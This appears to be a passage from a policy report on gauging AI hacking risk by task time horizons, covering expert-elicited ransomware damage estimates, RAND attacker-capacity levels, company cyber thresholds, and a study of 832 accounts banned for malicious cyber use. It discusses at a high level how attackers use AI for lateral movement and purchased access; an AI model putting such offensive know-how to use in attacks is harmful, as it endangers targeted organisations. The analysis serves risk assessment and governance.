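To add AI to their risk model, Murray and colleagues made several factors depend on the hardest task an AI system could do in Cybench or in BountyBench, a set of tests based on real software flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench challenges. They assumed these were the 20 with the shortest first solve times, which put its limit at 45 minutes. They then looked for the hardest challenge below that limit for which they had estimates of the effect on attackers. This was an 11-minute challenge in the version of the risk model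 that used human experts and a 43-minute challenge in the version that used simulated experts.

Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in the ransomware scenario. Collecting such estimates is slow, so for the other scenarios the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. They also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario, with these results.

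| Hardest Cybench challenge solved | Most likely chance of success | Most likely annual damage | 90% range for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes | 1.6% | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| More than 5 hours | 4.4% | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The probabilities in this table are the modes of skewed simulated distributions, so they cannot be compared with the 6.4% in the calculation without AI. Comparing the two rows with each other is valid, but the lower row also assumes a harder BountyBench task.

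This calculation uses first solve times only to rank the challenges, so numbering them by difficulty would have worked just as well. The experts disagreed widely about the important judgement, which is how much an AI system that can solve a given challenge would help a criminal. The human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' did.

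The simulated estimates also implied, oddly, that expected damage fell in two of the nine scenarios when attackers gained access to the AI of late 2025. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated experts predicting that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the overly narrow ranges in those experts' estimates. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

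### Attacker tiers based on people, months and money

The ransomware groups in that example belong to OC3, the third of five levels of "operational capacity". Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised this scale for the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is about preventing the theft of AI systems. Each level describes the people, time and money behind an operation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same levels to work out how much protection a company's research secrets need.

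Expressing the levels in person-hours makes them comparable with an AI system's time horizon. In the table, "several days" means three to five days, "several months" means three to six months, and "years" means two or three years, all at full-time hours.

| Level | People and time | Maximum budget | Total labour | Labour per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur for several days | $1,000 | 24 to 40 hours | 24 to 40 hours |
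| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million | 5,000 to 10,000 hours | 500 to 1,000 hours |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with rare expertise for years | $1 billion | 4 to 6 million hours | 4,000 to 6,000 hours |

An AI system with a 40-hour horizon would match the labour in an OC1 operation. For OC3, the horizon needed depends on whether it is compared with total labour or labour per person. Labour per person is the closer match because a horizon measures serial labour, and ten copies of a system could do the work of ten people if the work divides well. Using total labour instead would raise the horizon needed tenfold, which would take another 19 months to reach at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

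Even labour per person is only a rough guide, because a level describes the resources available to an operation, not the length of one task. An OC3 group could spend months on a single hard target or make hundreds of shorter attempts. In the ransomware example, a completed attack takes 80 hours of work. A system with an 80-hour horizon might complete many of such a group's attacks but fail at the hardest operation the group could attempt.

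The levels also include advantages that hours do not measure. An OC3 operation starts with substantial attack infrastructure already in place, and an OC5 operation can use access that a state has built up over decades. Money is also hard to convert into capability. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions earlier work in which cost estimates for offensive operations varied by six orders of magnitude, which is also the difference between the largest budgets at OC1 and OC5.

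Zhang's taxonomy describes attackers by six attributes, including skill, organisation and money. Another attribute, "time horizon", is how long an attacker pursues a goal, including preparation, and is unrelated to the time horizon of an AI system. The attribute's five tiers run from less than 24 hours to six months or more.

Zhang based these tiers on two sets of data and acknowledges that they cover different phases of an attack. For physical attacks, Zhang used the planning times in 272 terrorism cases, which cover the period before an attack. The hacking data are Mandiant's dwell times, which start once the attacker is inside.

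Converting a tier to person-hours requires knowing how many people worked and how often. One attacker who works a day a week for six months puts in 208 hours and belongs in the top tier. An organisation of 30 to 100 people working full time for five days puts in 1,200 to 4,000 hours but belongs in the second-lowest tier, which covers one to seven days.

An attacker's tier can also fall as the attacker becomes more dangerous. If AI agents let a group finish a month-long operation in a day, the group would drop to a lower tier. Zhang included the two shortest tiers partly because AI may shorten attacks in this way. The tiers are more useful for planning a test, since evaluators can state in advance whether they assume an attacker who will give up after a week or one who will persist for a year.

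### Company thresholds

Nearly all the published safety policies of leading AI companies include a threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on what a model can do and does not specify a number of hours. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which it could do by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

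OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's tests, which cover professional capture-the-flag challenges, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

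GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI had grouped these challenges by the skill level its own expert judged they required, without using solve times. According to OpenAI, the older model fell short on consistency, which matters partly because repeated failures can give an attacker away. On the web-application test, which is meant to measure consistency, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

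A threshold in hours would also have been hard to apply. If the threshold had been eight hours, or one working day, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been below it with the smaller token budget in the Lyptus study and above it with the larger one.

Governments have mostly left these choices to the companies. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to document and disclose how they manage risk. Zhang notes that for severe misuse, including hacking, governments have largely enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

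### Skill and risk in 832 banned accounts

A threshold based on difficulty makes sense only if the ability to do harder tasks allows more harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Each account's risk score, from 0 to 100, was the sum of points for the threat the user posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential impact. A user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques for which a user sought the AI's help had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

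The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used AI for 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used it for more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score mainly to the software it had built around Claude.

These results are a good reason not to judge attackers by skill alone, but they are weaker evidence on whether harder attacks do more harm. The score measures how concerning an account is, not how much damage it caused, so a user who never attacked anyone could still score highly. The researchers also rated users' skill, not how many hours an expert would need for the work. If AI supplies skills that users lack, a beginner could carry out a difficult attack. The user's skill would then matter less, but the difficulty of what the AI can do might matter more.

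The way accounts entered the study could also have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic mostly notices users who are either unusually skilled or doing something unusually alarming, the data would be missing users who are neither, and skill and risk would look less closely related than they are.

Asking AI for help with moving between machines inside a network was the best single sign of a high-risk user. The 54 users who did so averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This fits the idea that attackers who use AI for the later, more demanding stages of an attack are more dangerous, but the scoring system gives such activity a high weight, which partly explains the result.

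### The case for a time band

Time bands would classify AI systems by their hacking horizon. The bands might be under 30 minutes, up to a working day, up to a working week, and longer.

The main advantage of measuring in time is that people who know nothing about hacking understand a day of skilled work, while a Cybench score of 82% means little to someone who has never seen the test. When models solve every task in a test, researchers can also switch to longer tasks and keep the same unit.

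A band based on hours could also give companies and governments early warning and a rough estimate of how long they have to prepare. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a horizon takes about 13 months to grow from an eight-hour day to a 40-hour week.

Bands would be harder to compare than they look. The estimates for mid-2025 models, six minutes and one hour, fall in different bands. The uncertainty range of a single estimate can also span more than one band, as METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks would.

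A rule could address some of this by fixing the success rate, the token budget and the kind of expert whose times count. It would also need tasks long enough for the leading models to fail, and the existing tests are running out of them. The warning could come too late if progress speeds up, as it seemed to with the models of April 2026.

### Objections to time bands

One objection is that short tasks can do a lot of harm if attackers repeat them often enough. In the ransomware example, the work each attempt takes limits how many attempts a group can make. If AI halved that work, a group could make twice as many and expected damage could double, even if the AI could do only short parts of each attack. Of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, phishing by amateurs had the largest increase in damage from the AI of late 2025. However, that result comes from simulated experts,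 and neither benchmark tests phishing.

Attempts could increase by less than the saving in labour would allow. Some experts in the ransomware study doubted that criminals would use all the extra capacity, because more attacks would be more likely to attract attention. A supporter of time bands could also answer this objection by reporting the cost of each successful attack alongside the band. A fall in that cost would be a warning of cheap, large-scale attacks even if the horizon stayed the same.

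Attackers can also pay to skip difficult work. In another of the nine scenarios, one to three people with about $10,000 buy stolen login details, take a company's data and demand money. Suppose an attack requires 40 hours of work, including 30 to get in. On the flatter curve used earlier (b = 0.6), a system with a 3.2-hour horizon has about a 10% chance of completing the whole attack. If the attacker buys access, the same system has a 27% chance of completing the remaining 10 hours of work.

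Evaluators can account for attackers who buy access by starting some tests inside the network, as AISI does on The Last Ones. A system could then have one time horizon for complete attacks and another for attacks that start with purchased access. This would make the bands more informative but somewhat more complicated.

The hardest objection to answer is that expert time does not account for defenders. Lohn lists the time attacks take among nine arguments for a defensive advantage. A longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it, so a faster agent can be more dangerous than a slower one with the same horizon. Expert time also does not measure how many mistakes an attacker can survive, which made a large difference in the earlier calculation for simulated networks.

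A supporter could reply that a band describes the AI system, which will face many different defenders, and that other measures of ability have the same limitation. OpenAI's definition of High refers to reasonably well-defended targets, but the simulated networks in its tests had no defences or monitoring that could interrupt an attack.
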